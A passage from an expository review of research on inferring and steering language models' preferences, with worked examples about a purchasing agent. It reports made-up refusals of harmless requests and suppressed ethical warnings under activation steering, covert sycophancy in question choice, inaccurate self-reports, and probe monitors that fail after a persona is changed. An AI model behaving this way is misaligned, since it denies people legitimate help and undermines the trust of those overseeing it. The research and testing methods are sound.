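A model with accurate beliefs and r = 5 makes exactly the same diagnoses as a model with r = 1 that overestimates every patient's odds of illness by a factor of five. But the two need different corrections, and they would act differently if a laboratory supplied the probability. If the laboratory put the risk at 20%, the first model would still diagnose illness because it gives more weight to missed cases, while the second would not, provided it accepted the laboratory's figure.

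### Separating costs from beliefs

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) deal with this by asking for the belief separately. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout short descriptions of patients, and ran GPT-5 with both high and minimal reasoning. The model estimated the probability of a disease in one conversation, and in another it could decide whether the patient had the disease or defer the decision. The cases covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in infants.

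The researchers then looked for the costs that best explained the decisions, given the stated probabilities. There are three costs, for a false alarm (F), a missed disease (M) and deferring (D), so the expected cost of each action is

ill: (1 − p) × F

healthy: p × M

defer: D

With F = 1, M = 5 and D = 0.5, for example, the choice with the lowest expected cost is "healthy" when the probability of illness is below 10%, "ill" when it is above 50%, and deferring in between. Real decisions don't follow such thresholds perfectly, so the researchers use a random utility model in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(−expected cost). With only two actions, this gives the same logistic curve as the Bradley-Terry model. Multiplying all three costs by ten doesn't change which action has the lowest expected cost, but it makes the predicted choices less random, so the researchers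 interpret only the ratios between the costs.

The researchers measured consistency by counting how often a model's decision had the lowest expected cost, given its stated probability and a set of costs. They did this both with costs fitted to the model's decisions and with costs the model reported when asked.

| Model | Costs reported in general | Costs reported for each patient | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
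|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs explain most decisions, and for three of the four models they do much better than the reported costs. For Llama, the costs reported for each patient do almost as well. The reported ratio of the cost of a missed disease to the cost of a false alarm also tended to be higher than the ratio the models' decisions implied.

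Both comparisons need caution. The models were asked what the costs "should be", so a model could have given a sound opinion about medicine without describing its own decisions. A model can also score high on consistency without weighing costs subtly. One that defers for every patient scores 100% with a deferral cost of zero, and Yamin and colleagues report that some models almost always deferred under the ordinary prompt. On diabetes, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was 98.6% consistent with its fitted costs and 0% consistent with its reported ones. This would happen if it nearly always deferred although its reported costs never favoured deferring.

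The method also assumes that the stated probability is the one behind the decision. The researchers tested this by adding random error to the stated probabilities. Errors of about 10% changed the typical cost ratio under the ordinary prompt by at most 2.5%. Averaging five stated probabilities instead of using one changed it by less than 2%. Random error therefore has little effect, but a consistent bias could make the fitted costs wrong. This would happen if a model stated 20% but acted as though the risk were 56%, and distorted every other probability in the same way. Such a model would still pass the researchers' other two checks, which were whether diagnoses become more frequent as the stated probability rises and whether decisions contain information about the patient that the stated probability leaves out.

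### Telling the model which costs to use

To test whether an operator can change an agent's implied costs, Yamin and colleagues stated various costs in the prompt and re-estimated the model's costs from its new decisions. The cost ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often stopped short of the target or overshot it. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land near the target, but its costs still moved away from the target in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, they did so in 25% of settings, and DeepSeek R1's costs did so even more often. A hospital that tells a model to treat missed cases as eight times as costly as false alarms therefore can't assume that the model will follow that instruction.

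The experiment also tested whether the original fit could predict the effect of a new prompt. For each set of prescribed costs, the researchers calculated how much the model's total loss should fall if it adopted those costs and kept its beliefs. The predicted and actual reductions had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers used costs refitted to the new decisions, but that calculation used the same decisions it was meant to predict.

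Predictions failed when the prompt supplied the true probability of disease instead. If this corrected the models' beliefs and left their preferences unchanged, the models with the least accurate beliefs should have benefited most, but the correlation was −0.26. The models became more willing to decide, as though they now had a stronger preference against deferring. Inserting a model's own earlier estimate into the prompt had a similar effect, although it gave the model no new information about the patient.

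The fitted costs therefore no longer held once the prompt included a probability, even though the task and the patients were the same. Perhaps a model that isn't given a probability doesn't estimate one before deciding. In that case, the ordinary decisions never combined a belief with a set of costs, and the fitted costs only summarise some other process.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models from ten developers carry out the task they chose, whereas in the diagnosis study nothing happened to the model after it decided. A model wrote "A" or "B" on the first line of its answer and then began work on that option.

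In one experiment, models chose between two versions of the same kind of task, one twice as long as the other. The tedious tasks were converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals. The creative ones were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. If models were only avoiding extra writing, they would choose the shorter version equally often in both groups, after adjusting for how much text each task required. Many models instead chose it more often when the task was tedious. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, this difference was larger in models with greater general capability (correlation 0.83). Among the nine that don't reason, the correlation was 0.58, which could be due to chance.

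Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, but the identification problem applies here too. All three tedious tasks have right and wrong answers, unlike the creative ones. A model could choose 80 temperature conversions over 160 because it expects to make a mistake somewhere in the longer task, even if it has no aversion to tedium. Comparing tedious tasks that have no wrong answers with creative tasks that do would help separate the two explanations.

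Another experiment had models choose between pairs of questions, most of them from the website Quora. Models tended to choose questions that asked them to explain concepts and to avoid those that asked for product recommendations or ethical judgments. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers estimated that models would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. They interpret this as covert sycophancy, in which a model avoids telling people what they don't want to hear by answering something else. A model might also avoid these questions because its developers trained it to be careful with sensitive subjects. In ordinary use, a model can't swap one user's question for another, so it is unclear how this preference would affect its behavior.

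The third experiment used descriptions of professional work from GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations. Models tended to choose scientific and technical work over real estate and retail. They agreed less about these tasks than about questions, with a median correlation between two models' rankings of 0.53 for sectors of the economy and 0.79 for types of question. If this holds more widely, question-and-answer tests overstate how much an operator can learn about one agent's preferences from another's.

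To save money, the researchers cut off each answer to a GDPval task at 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs. The models didn't know about the limit when they chose, so their choices may still reflect a preference about doing the whole task. But the experiment didn't test whether an agent would work carefully, or give up sooner, on a task it had rejected. Requiring models to do the work makes their choices consequential only if they have some stake in what they work on, and the researchers were partly trying to find out whether they do.

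As in the earlier work on stated preferences, more capable models produced fewer preference cycles. On the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the cycle rate (on a logarithmic scale) was −0.67. Position bias explains some of this. Because the researchers randomised the order of the options, a model that always chose the first option would produce as many cycles as one that chose at random. When they excluded models with strong position bias, the correlation weakened slightly to −0.60 for the questions, but for professional tasks it weakened to −0.25 and was no longer distinguishable from chance.

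The researchers prefer the results for all 20 models, because contradictory choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable for describing the models, but the cause affects what a company should do. It can deal with position bias by varying the order of its lists, but contradictory preferences between kinds of work would need a different remedy. On professional tasks, there is only weak evidence that capable models have more orderly preferences, beyond having less position bias.

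### What a budget can reveal

Choices between two tasks show which one a model prefers, but not how much of one it would give up for the other. Economists study such trade-offs by changing prices and watching what a buyer with a fixed budget buys. The standard test of whether those purchases are consistent is the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

Suppose the purchasing agent has €100 a month for boxes of paper and toner cartridges. In January, paper costs €10 and toner €20, and the agent buys 2 boxes and 4 cartridges. In February, the prices are swapped, and it buys 4 boxes and 2 cartridges. February's purchase would have cost only €80 in January, so the agent's January choice revealed that it preferred January's combination. But January's purchase would also have cost only €80 in February, when the agent rejected it. If its preferences are the same in both months and it would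 rather have more supplies than fewer, these choices contradict each other.

GARP forbids such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of purchases. If a series of choices reveals that one combination is at least as good as another, the agent must never buy the second when the first would have cost less. An agent that bought 6 boxes and 2 cartridges in January, and 2 boxes and 6 cartridges in February, would pass. Each purchase would have cost €140 in the other month, more than the agent spent that month, so neither choice reveals a preference between the two combinations.

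Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967, shows that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function that rises with the quantities bought would make every purchase the best available one. An agent can fail this test because the function must rise with the amounts of paper and toner and may depend on nothing else. Without these restrictions, almost any behaviour would maximise some utility function.

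However, a short test is easy to pass. If an agent spent its €100 at random in both months, with every split equally likely, it would contradict itself only about 11% of the time. If the budget changed but prices didn't, an agent that spent all its money could never fail. A convincing test needs many budgets with different relative prices and a comparison with a buyer that chooses at random.

Passing even a long test doesn't show whether the agent's aims are good. An agent that spends its whole budget on toner every month because its manager's brother sells toner satisfies GARP, as does one that consistently buys whatever harms the company most. The test also doesn't identify the agent's beliefs. An agent may buy toner because it wrongly thinks the office is about to run out. And because the test covers only the choices in the data, it doesn't guarantee that the agent will make the same trade-offs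 when it buys laptops or negotiates with another agent.

### From one game to another

Preferences are harder to infer when the result of a choice depends on someone else. In a public goods game, each of two players receives 10 tokens per round and decides how many to contribute. Suppose each token a model contributes returns 0.6 tokens to itself and 0.8 to its partner. The model loses 0.4 tokens for each one it contributes, so a generous model may contribute but a selfish one won't. But if the partner copies the model's last move, each token contributed also brings the model 0.8 tokens in the next round, so a selfish model that plans ahead will contribute as well.

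Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, try to estimate the model's aims and its planning together. They describe its preferences with the formula

U = m × [(1 − a) × X + a × Y] − q × |X − Y| + v × E

Here X is the model's own payoff, Y is its partner's, and E is the effect on the environment. The altruism parameter a sets how the model divides its concern for money between itself and its partner. The weights on money, inequality and the environment are m, q and v. Five more parameters describe how the model turns its preferences into moves, including how much it discounts the future, how often it looks only one round ahead and how often it picks at random.

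The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games of up to five rounds: the public goods game, a game in which players lose money if they jointly contribute too little, and a game in which they draw on a shared stock that can collapse. The partner was a script whose rule the model could read, which removed much of the uncertainty about the model's beliefs.

They also gave the models ten established tests of preferences, such as dividing money between oneself and another person, and five tests of their own design. In these tests, all three models weighted their own payoff and their partner's about equally. In the games, they showed almost no altruism. This difference also appeared in the last round, when there is nothing left to plan for, so poor planning can't fully explain it. In all three games, the models earned more for themselves than predicted from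 their choices in the 15 tests.

Parameters fitted in one game predicted play in other games more successfully. The researchers gave the models 23 personas with different priorities, such as caring only about the environment, and used the parameters fitted in one game to predict moves in the others without adjustment. They compared these predictions with the moves of an ideal player that planned perfectly and pursued the persona's intended priorities. The fitted parameters usually predicted the models' moves at least as accurately as this benchmark, with a few modest exceptions.

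This is some of the best evidence that researchers can carry something from one task to another, but what carries over may not be a lasting preference. The model read the same persona in every game, so the instructions alone could have made its play similar. The transferred fit also includes habits of planning and choosing, and Abels and colleagues say their method doesn't uniquely separate these from preferences. The priorities also didn't all carry over equally. When the persona cared only about the environment, the target for the environmental weight was 1 in both games, but the estimate was 0.99 in the game about avoiding losses and 0.42 in the game with the shared stock. The models may have followed the instruction less closely in the second game. Or the motives may be hard to tell apart there, since restraint can protect a player's own earnings as well as the stock.

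### When beliefs and values don't produce the action

Knowing an agent's beliefs and values accurately may not be enough to predict its actions. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, using the small model gpt-oss-20b. The model had to cross a 9×9 grid, collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers used the model's internal activity to estimate its belief about its position, and used its moves to infer how much it valued each position.

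The belief-action gap is the expected value the model loses by not choosing the best move given its own belief. Suppose the model believes there is a 60% chance it is in a position where going up is worth 1 and going down is worth 0, and a 40% chance it is in one where the values are reversed. Going up has an expected value of 0.6 and going down 0.4, so a model that goes down has a gap of 0.2. The remaining loss comes from not knowing its position, and better information could remove it.

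Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 after it reasoned. Its estimated belief about the state of the grid became less precise as it reasoned, so more precise beliefs don't explain the improvement. In three examples the researchers give, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

The gap depends on how well the researchers inferred the model's values, and the inferred values fit poorly. They predicted 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Some of the apparent gap may therefore be error in the estimated values, and some of the improvement may come from a better fit.

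In a separate experiment in the same study, the model's action changed easily while its goal stayed the same. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning and added a sentence saying that its second-choice move was correct. When the move it would otherwise have made had a probability below 70%, the model always switched. Even when that probability was 95% or more, it switched in 62.5% of cases. Preferences inferred from an agent's past actions may therefore depend partly on what its reasoning happened to contain. The study used one model on one map and didn't test whether the inferred values would predict moves on another map.

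### Habits that carry over

Some patterns in an agent's behaviour can be carried to new tasks without inferring its beliefs or values. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded how 18 models handled 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, three times each. Another model then classified the runs along 23 dimensions, including whether the agent asks questions before answering, states its assumptions, or explains that the user's requirements conflict. The resulting profile describes the agent's habits without inferring what it is trying to achieve.

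Profiles built from one set of tasks remained recognisable in a separate set. In a related test with eight models and 17 new tasks, a simple classifier compared two models at a time and matched runs to the right model on a task it had not seen 92.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model's family was a less reliable guide to its behaviour. The GPT-5.6 models behaved very similarly, but Claude Opus and Claude Haiku differed considerably.

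Asking the models about their habits was also unreliable, since their descriptions of themselves matched their most common behaviour on only about half of the dimensions. Prompts changed some habits easily and others hardly at all. A model trained on another model's runs kept much of its original profile.

For some purposes, an operator only needs to know an agent's habits. If the purchasing agent rarely states its assumptions when it orders paper, the company can reasonably expect the same when it books freight, and require it to list them. But habits don't show what trade-offs the agent would make. A profile of this kind could show that the agent tends to choose a supplier without asking about the budget, but not the price at which it would drop a Danish supplier.

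## Does anything inside the model correspond to the fitted utilities?

A company that knows how its agent traded price against nationality when buying paper still has to guess how it will buy freight, because the 4-point bonus for Danish suppliers may only summarise the paper orders. But if the model computes something like this bonus whenever it compares offers, and its choice depends on the result, the bonus should reappear in freight, and changing it inside the model should change what the agent buys. Researchers have looked inside models for a quantity that matches the fitted utilities. They have found one that predicts choices well in two models and can be used to control them in one of the two. Which options score highly on this quantity depends on the character the prompt tells the model to play.

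### Reading and changing a model's activations

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations or hidden states, for every token and passes the list to the next layer. In Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, each list has 5,376 numbers. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to predict something, such as the utility of an outcome the model has just read about.

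Suppose the list had only three numbers, 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3, and the probe's weights were 1, 2 and 0. The probe's score would be 3.2. Steering means changing the activations while the model runs, usually by adding a multiple of a fixed list of numbers. Adding a tenth of the probe's weights would change the activations to 0.3, 1.7 and −0.3 and raise the score to 3.7. If the model's choices depend on what the probe measures, this should shift them too.

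Mazeika and colleagues trained probes on three Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each model read one outcome at a time, and the probe predicted the mean and variance of that outcome's utility. For the smallest model, the probe predicted choices little better than chance. For the largest, it was almost as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. They conclude that larger models represent utilities internally.

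Some of this trend has simpler explanations. A small model's choices fit a utility function poorly, so there is less for a probe to find. Larger models also have more activations, which gives the fitting procedure more possible probes. The test is informative only if it includes outcomes the probe wasn't trained on, because a probe with more weights than there are outcomes can usually give each of the 500 outcomes any value, and so reproduce the fitted utilities.

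Even a probe that passes a strict test may detect information that the model doesn't use. For example, a probe could probably detect whether a listing mentions Denmark, because the word is in the model's input, but the agent might still choose by price alone. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) makes this point about probes in general, and *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that combining a probe with steering is a stronger test than using either alone.

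A direction that is good for reading information from a model can be poor for controlling its behaviour. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered a small Llama model that had received conflicting instructions. One direction, averaged from several probes, raised the study's measure of the intended behaviour from 0.132 to 0.530. The direction that best separated the cases raised it only to 0.156, and made the model refuse and repeat itself. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), restricting probes to directions with large effects on later layers lowered their median accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4%, but improved steering by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. Ordinary probes therefore seem to rely partly on information that has little influence on the output.

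### A direction that predicts choices

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) combined probes with steering in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to carry out, and fitted a utility to each of 6,000 tasks, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They trained a probe on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 to adjust its settings and tested it on the other 1,000. The probe read the activations at the marker that ends the user's message, just before the model begins its answer.

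On the held-out tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. For comparison, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same project, found a correlation of 0.94 between two measurements of Gemma's utilities. When the researchers left a whole topic, such as coding, out of the probe's training and then tested the probe on it, the correlations were 0.834 for Gemma and 0.872 for Qwen.

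A probe could predict the utilities fairly well just by recognising the topic, since Gemma tends to choose mathematics and fiction and avoid harmful requests. To check this, the researchers trained another probe on the output of a separate model that encodes what a text is about. This probe predicted the utilities less well, especially for new topics.

The probe's scores also changed when the model's preferences changed but the task stayed the same, which couldn't happen if the probe read only the task. After prompts such as "you adore cheese", changes in the probe's scores for tasks about cheese correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. In another test, the researchers changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or hated a particular subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the task about that subject had the largest change in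 score out of 50 tasks.

However, the scores also separated true statements from false ones, even though the researchers had trained the probe only on choices between tasks. The direction may therefore encode something broader than preference, such as approval. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) supports this possibility. It found a single direction in a smaller Qwen model that affects value judgments, sentiment ratings and decisions about whether a statement is true.

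### What steering changes

To test whether the direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations for one task's words and subtracted it from the activations for the other task's words. At a strength of 6% of the activations' average size, Gemma chose the task with the added direction about 99% of the time. Reversing the signs reduced this to about 1%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose this range of strengths after seeing some of the results, but that choice alone is unlikely to explain such a large effect.

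The earlier report, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found only a weak effect. The result depends heavily on which layer is steered. Steering works best at layer 23 and hardly at all above layer 35, while the probe predicts best at layer 32.

Steering along the direction can change Gemma's choices, but the model may not need the direction to make them. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations, 98% to 99% of the choices stayed the same. Removing a random direction changed more of them. The researchers think Gemma's choices depend on many directions, so the others can make up for the loss of this one. They also found that several other directions predict preferences among familiar kinds of task, but only the original one predicts them well on new topics.

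On Qwen, steering barely worked, even though the probe was more accurate.

| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities of new tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Correlation with utilities of tasks on new topics | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| Change in choices between negative and positive steering | 94 percentage points | 6 percentage points |

The Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks, but even steering up to 40 times as strong didn't produce a large effect. Qwen may be harder to steer with a single direction because it activates only some of its parts for each token. Or the probe may be detecting a by-product of Qwen's choices. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

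The same direction also affects Gemma's behaviour outside choices between two tasks. Adding it throughout the text raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and subtracting it made Gemma invent safety concerns and refuse some harmless requests. The researchers also gave Gemma long business documents containing an ethical problem, such as a finance chief about to tip off a friend about an acquisition. Adding the direction to the words describing the problem suppressed the warning Gemma would otherwise have given. When they subtracted it from the same part of a harmless version, Gemma raised a false alarm 49% of the time, compared with 2% when they steered a neutral passage instead.

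This is some of the best evidence that a quantity fitted to choices can influence other behaviour. But the researchers changed the activations artificially, so the result doesn't show that ordinary differences in utility have the same effect. In Zhou and Ackerman's essay experiments, which used other models, such differences had little or no effect on the quality of the work. An agent's preference for Danish suppliers could be too weak to affect how carefully it fills in a form, even if shifting its activations far enough along the same direction would make it refuse the job.

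### One direction, different personas

A persona is the character a model plays, which the company using it can set in the prompt. Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to be a man who enjoys cruelty, and compared the probe's scores for 500 harmful tasks and harmless versions of them. They supplied an answer that carried out each task and read the score at the end of it. For the default assistant, harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones on average. For the evil persona, they scored 1.15 points higher. The comparison probe, trained on the separate text model, still scored harmful tasks lower for the evil persona, so the wording of the conversation is unlikely to explain the reversal.

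The scores reversed cleanly only on Gemma at the end of the answer. At the end of the user's message on Gemma, and at both points on Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks shrank but didn't reverse.

The researchers also fitted separate utilities for six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the default assistant's, so a probe that only reproduced the assistant's preferences would predict the evil persona's slightly worse than chance. But when the assistant's probe was applied to the evil persona's activations, its predictions correlated at 0.243 with that persona's utilities. This is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation, but in the right direction. Every persona's probe predicted every other persona's utilities better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would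 suggest.

Steering with the assistant's direction worked on all six personas, raising the chance of choosing the favoured task from about 5% to about 95% on average. It could even make the evil persona choose a harmless task over a harmful one, which is evidence that the direction does more than make the model follow its persona more closely. The personas seem to share part of the mechanism that marks a task as attractive, while preferring different tasks.

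Given these results, it is misleading to speak of "the model's utility function" without saying which prompt the model was given. Mazeika and colleagues had already fitted different rankings to a model playing different politicians. The probe results suggest that playing a role can also change which options the model internally represents as good. Gilg and colleagues looked for a set of preferences underlying all the personas and found no clear evidence of one.

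Some prompt changes matter much less. When Gemma was told "You are a helpful assistant", its utilities had a correlation of 0.975 with those it had without a persona. The correlation was about 0.45 at most for the six personas, but their prompts were long and stated what the character liked and hated. An agent's preferences might therefore change little if a company tells it to "act as a procurement officer", but a great deal if the prompt describes a patriotic Danish buyer. In either case, the company should measure the agent's preferences with the prompt it will use.

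The same applies to a company that uses a probe to monitor its agent. If a high score meant "harmless and helpful" when the probe was trained, it could mean "satisfyingly cruel" after a prompt changes the agent's persona.

Training a persona into the model's parameters can make the probe fail. When the researchers trained Qwen to behave as a sadist, the default assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at 0.05 with the assistant's. A probe did transfer to versions of a small Llama model trained to have different characters, but a company that retrains its agent can't assume that an old probe will measure the new preferences.

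### Rewriting a model's utilities

Training might also give a model better preferences. Mazeika and colleagues tried to replace the utilities of Llama-3.1-8B with those of a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen to represent the population. To simulate the assembly, they had the larger Llama-3.3-70B play six citizens for each question, each choosing between two outcomes. They took each citizen's age, job, income and home state from US census data and assigned a political party at random.

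If four of the six chose A, the researchers trained the small model to answer "A" with a probability of 67%. For a vote share of p, they minimised

loss = −p × ln P(A) − (1 − p) × ln P(B)

which is lowest when the model's probability of answering "A" equals p. A second term kept its activations on ordinary text close to their original values, to preserve its other abilities.

The small model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions left out of training. But those questions were about the same outcomes as the training questions. With 12,746 questions about 373 outcomes, each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average. The test therefore shows mainly that the model can compare familiar outcomes in new pairs. The researchers also report less political bias in the trained model's preferences over US policies, which they measured with the same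 kind of forced choice.

Only one test used a different format, open-ended questions. In its answers, the model named its own highest-utility outcome 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6% before training. The researchers describe this as mostly preserved, but the rate fell by nearly a fifth, and naming a favourite is still only a stated preference. They didn't test whether the training changed the model's advice, refusals or work. A purchasing agent trained this way might rate Danish and Portuguese contracts equally in a questionnaire but keep ordering from Denmark.

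The assembly's votes are also a questionable training target. If a population is evenly split, six randomly chosen citizens will still produce a majority for one side 69% of the time. Majority votes can also form preference cycles, as pooled answers can, so training a model to match an assembly doesn't guarantee coherent preferences. And if Llama-3.3-70B has a bias that shows in every citizen it plays, the small model will be trained on that bias as if it were public opinion.

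### Training for coherent decisions

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) instead let the user specify how bad each mistake is, and train the model to decide accordingly. The earlier study of medical decisions had found that specifying this in the prompt often failed to produce the intended trade-off. Yamin and colleagues trained six small Gemma and Qwen models on decisions such as whether to offer a student extra support.

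In one example, unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000. The model should offer support when its estimate of the dropout risk is above 100 / (100 + 1,000), or 9.1%. The researchers first asked each model for the risk five times without mentioning costs, and averaged the answers. They then trained the model to keep this average as its estimate and choose the action with the lower expected cost.

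Before training, between a quarter and a half of the models' direct answers contradicted the probability they had just stated. Mentioning costs in the prompt also shifted the probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points, beyond random variation. After training on direct answers, this shift fell to between 2 and 12 points, and every model contradicted itself less often.

The researchers tested the models on subjects and descriptions left out of the training. For five of the six models, the rate of contradictory decisions on new subjects was within 3 percentage points of the rate on familiar ones, and for the sixth it was lower. The models did worse with new ways of describing the costs. When training had left out a whole type of description, such as every kind of bet or trade, they still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of direct answers. Models trained to write out their reasoning usually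 did better, but on wholly new types of description, three of them did worse than they had with written reasoning before training.

Models also learned to detect when a prompt left out a cost. Without training, their direct answers correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to between 85% and 99.7%. This could help reduce bias, because a model's own preferences can influence its decision more when its instructions don't specify which factors matter.

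These tests differ more from the training examples than the citizens' assembly tests do. But every task was a choice between two actions based on a written description, and the models didn't use tools or carry out a series of steps. The study also didn't measure whether the models kept their own preferences between suppliers, countries or kinds of work.

If a model's beliefs are wrong, training it to follow them can make a bias more consistent. Yamin and colleagues say their measures certify "coherence rather than accuracy". Suppose the purchasing agent can move an order from a Portuguese supplier to a Danish one. Moving it costs €100 if the Portuguese delivery would have been on time, and leaving it costs €1,000 if the delivery is late. The real risk of a late delivery is 6%, so the agent should leave the order alone, but it believes the risk is 12%, and acting on that belief would lead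 it to move the order.

If the agent acts against its own estimate 30% of the time, it moves 70% of the orders to Denmark. After perfect coherence training, it moves all of them. Moving an order costs €34 more on average than leaving it, so the loss per order rises from about €24 to €34. If the agent had estimated the risk correctly, the same training would have cut its loss per order from about €10 to zero.

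But the trained agent is easier to correct. If the company finds the real figure of 6% in its delivery records and the agent accepts it, the trained agent will leave every order with the Portuguese supplier, while the untrained one would still move 30% of them.

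## How can an operator test an agent, and what follows from the result?

A company can test its purchasing agent by giving it realistic orders in a copy of the purchasing system, where no purchase is real. The company needs to find out whether the agent's choices vary at random, favor one option for a simple reason such as list order, or follow a ranking of suppliers that predicts what the agent will buy next. Researchers have mostly used the steps of such a test separately, on questionnaires, exams and mock shops. A test that combines them requires several hundred different orders and predictions that the company writes down before the agent runs.

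### Measuring the noise

The company starts by repeating identical runs. It might take 40 past orders, each with a Danish and a Portuguese offer on similar terms, and run each one 20 times with the same prompt, tools and settings.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores the consistency of repeated runs as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The same formula works for a choice of supplier if p is the share of runs in which the agent buys Danish. An agent that buys Danish in 55% of runs scores 0.01, one that does so in 95% scores 0.81, and one that always buys Danish and never Portuguese gets a perfect 1. The score measures how much the agent's choices vary but not which supplier it favours, since 45% and 55% both give 0.01. Tests of 15 models on two benchmarks found that recent gains in capability had brought only small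 improvements in reliability, so a company can't assume that a newer model will be more consistent.

Repeated runs also show how much results can differ when nothing has changed. Kaplan (2026) calls this a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He put the same 180 questions twice to each of 40 versions and settings of two small models. The two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40 cases, as chance would predict. Results for an unchanged model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so the company should run versions side by side when comparing them.

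### Separating the country from everything else

Each order then needs four versions. The Danish offer comes first in two and second in the other two. The company also swaps the addresses within each pair, so that the offer with a Danish address in one version has a Portuguese address in the other. Without the address swap, the agent might seem to favour Denmark when it actually favours the wording of one offer.

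Suppose the agent chooses the Danish offer 80% of the time when it comes first and 30% of the time when it comes second. The average is 55%, but position clearly matters more than country. Wang and colleagues handle this by adding a position term, α, to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(first option) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + u₁ − u₂))

Here u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of the first and second options. The two percentages give an α of about 1.12 and a Danish advantage of about 0.27, so the position effect is roughly four times as strong.

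These runs should use the prompt, persona and listing format that the agent will have at work. The reasoning setting matters too. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, three-quarters of them subtly harmful, and then asked it unrelated questions, such as whether it would accept more access than a task required. With reasoning on, it declined about as often as a version trained only on correct advice, but it declined 30 percentage points less often with reasoning off. If the company might turn reasoning off to save money, it should test the agent both ways.

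### How many orders does the test need?

An even-handed agent's share of Danish purchases over n independent choices has a standard error of 0.5/√n. To detect a lean 80% of the time with a test at the 5% level, the lean has to be about 2.8 standard errors. (The result must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant, and the other 0.84 ensures that it does so in 80% of tests.) For a lean of 5 percentage points,

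2.8 × 0.5 / √n = 0.05

so √n is 28 and n is 784. Telling 55% from 50% therefore takes about 780 independent choices, and even then the company will miss one such lean in five. Halving the lean quadruples the number of choices, so detecting 51% would take nearly 20,000.

Repeating one order 780 times gives a precise estimate for that order but doesn't meet this requirement, because the agent may behave differently when the goods, quantities or wording change. If the agent's chance of buying Danish varies between orders with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the company would need the following numbers to detect an average lean of 5 points.

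| Runs of each order | Different orders needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 784 |
| 4 | 343 | 1,372 |
| 20 | about 225 | about 4,500 |
| Unlimited | 196 | Unlimited |

The test needs at least 196 different orders, however many times each is repeated. The four versions of each order count roughly as four runs, so the full design takes about 1,400 runs.

Analysts often mistakenly count every run as separate evidence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) compared standard errors on two popular tests with and without adjusting for related questions, and found that the correct figure could be more than three times the naive one. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to cutting the sample to a ninth of its size. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, avoids the mistake by resampling whole questions, with all their repeats, when it estimates uncertainty.

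The library also corrects for running many tests. Without this correction, if the company tests 20 kinds of goods separately at the 5% level, an agent with no leanings has a 64% chance of showing at least one significant leaning.

### Predicting the choices in advance

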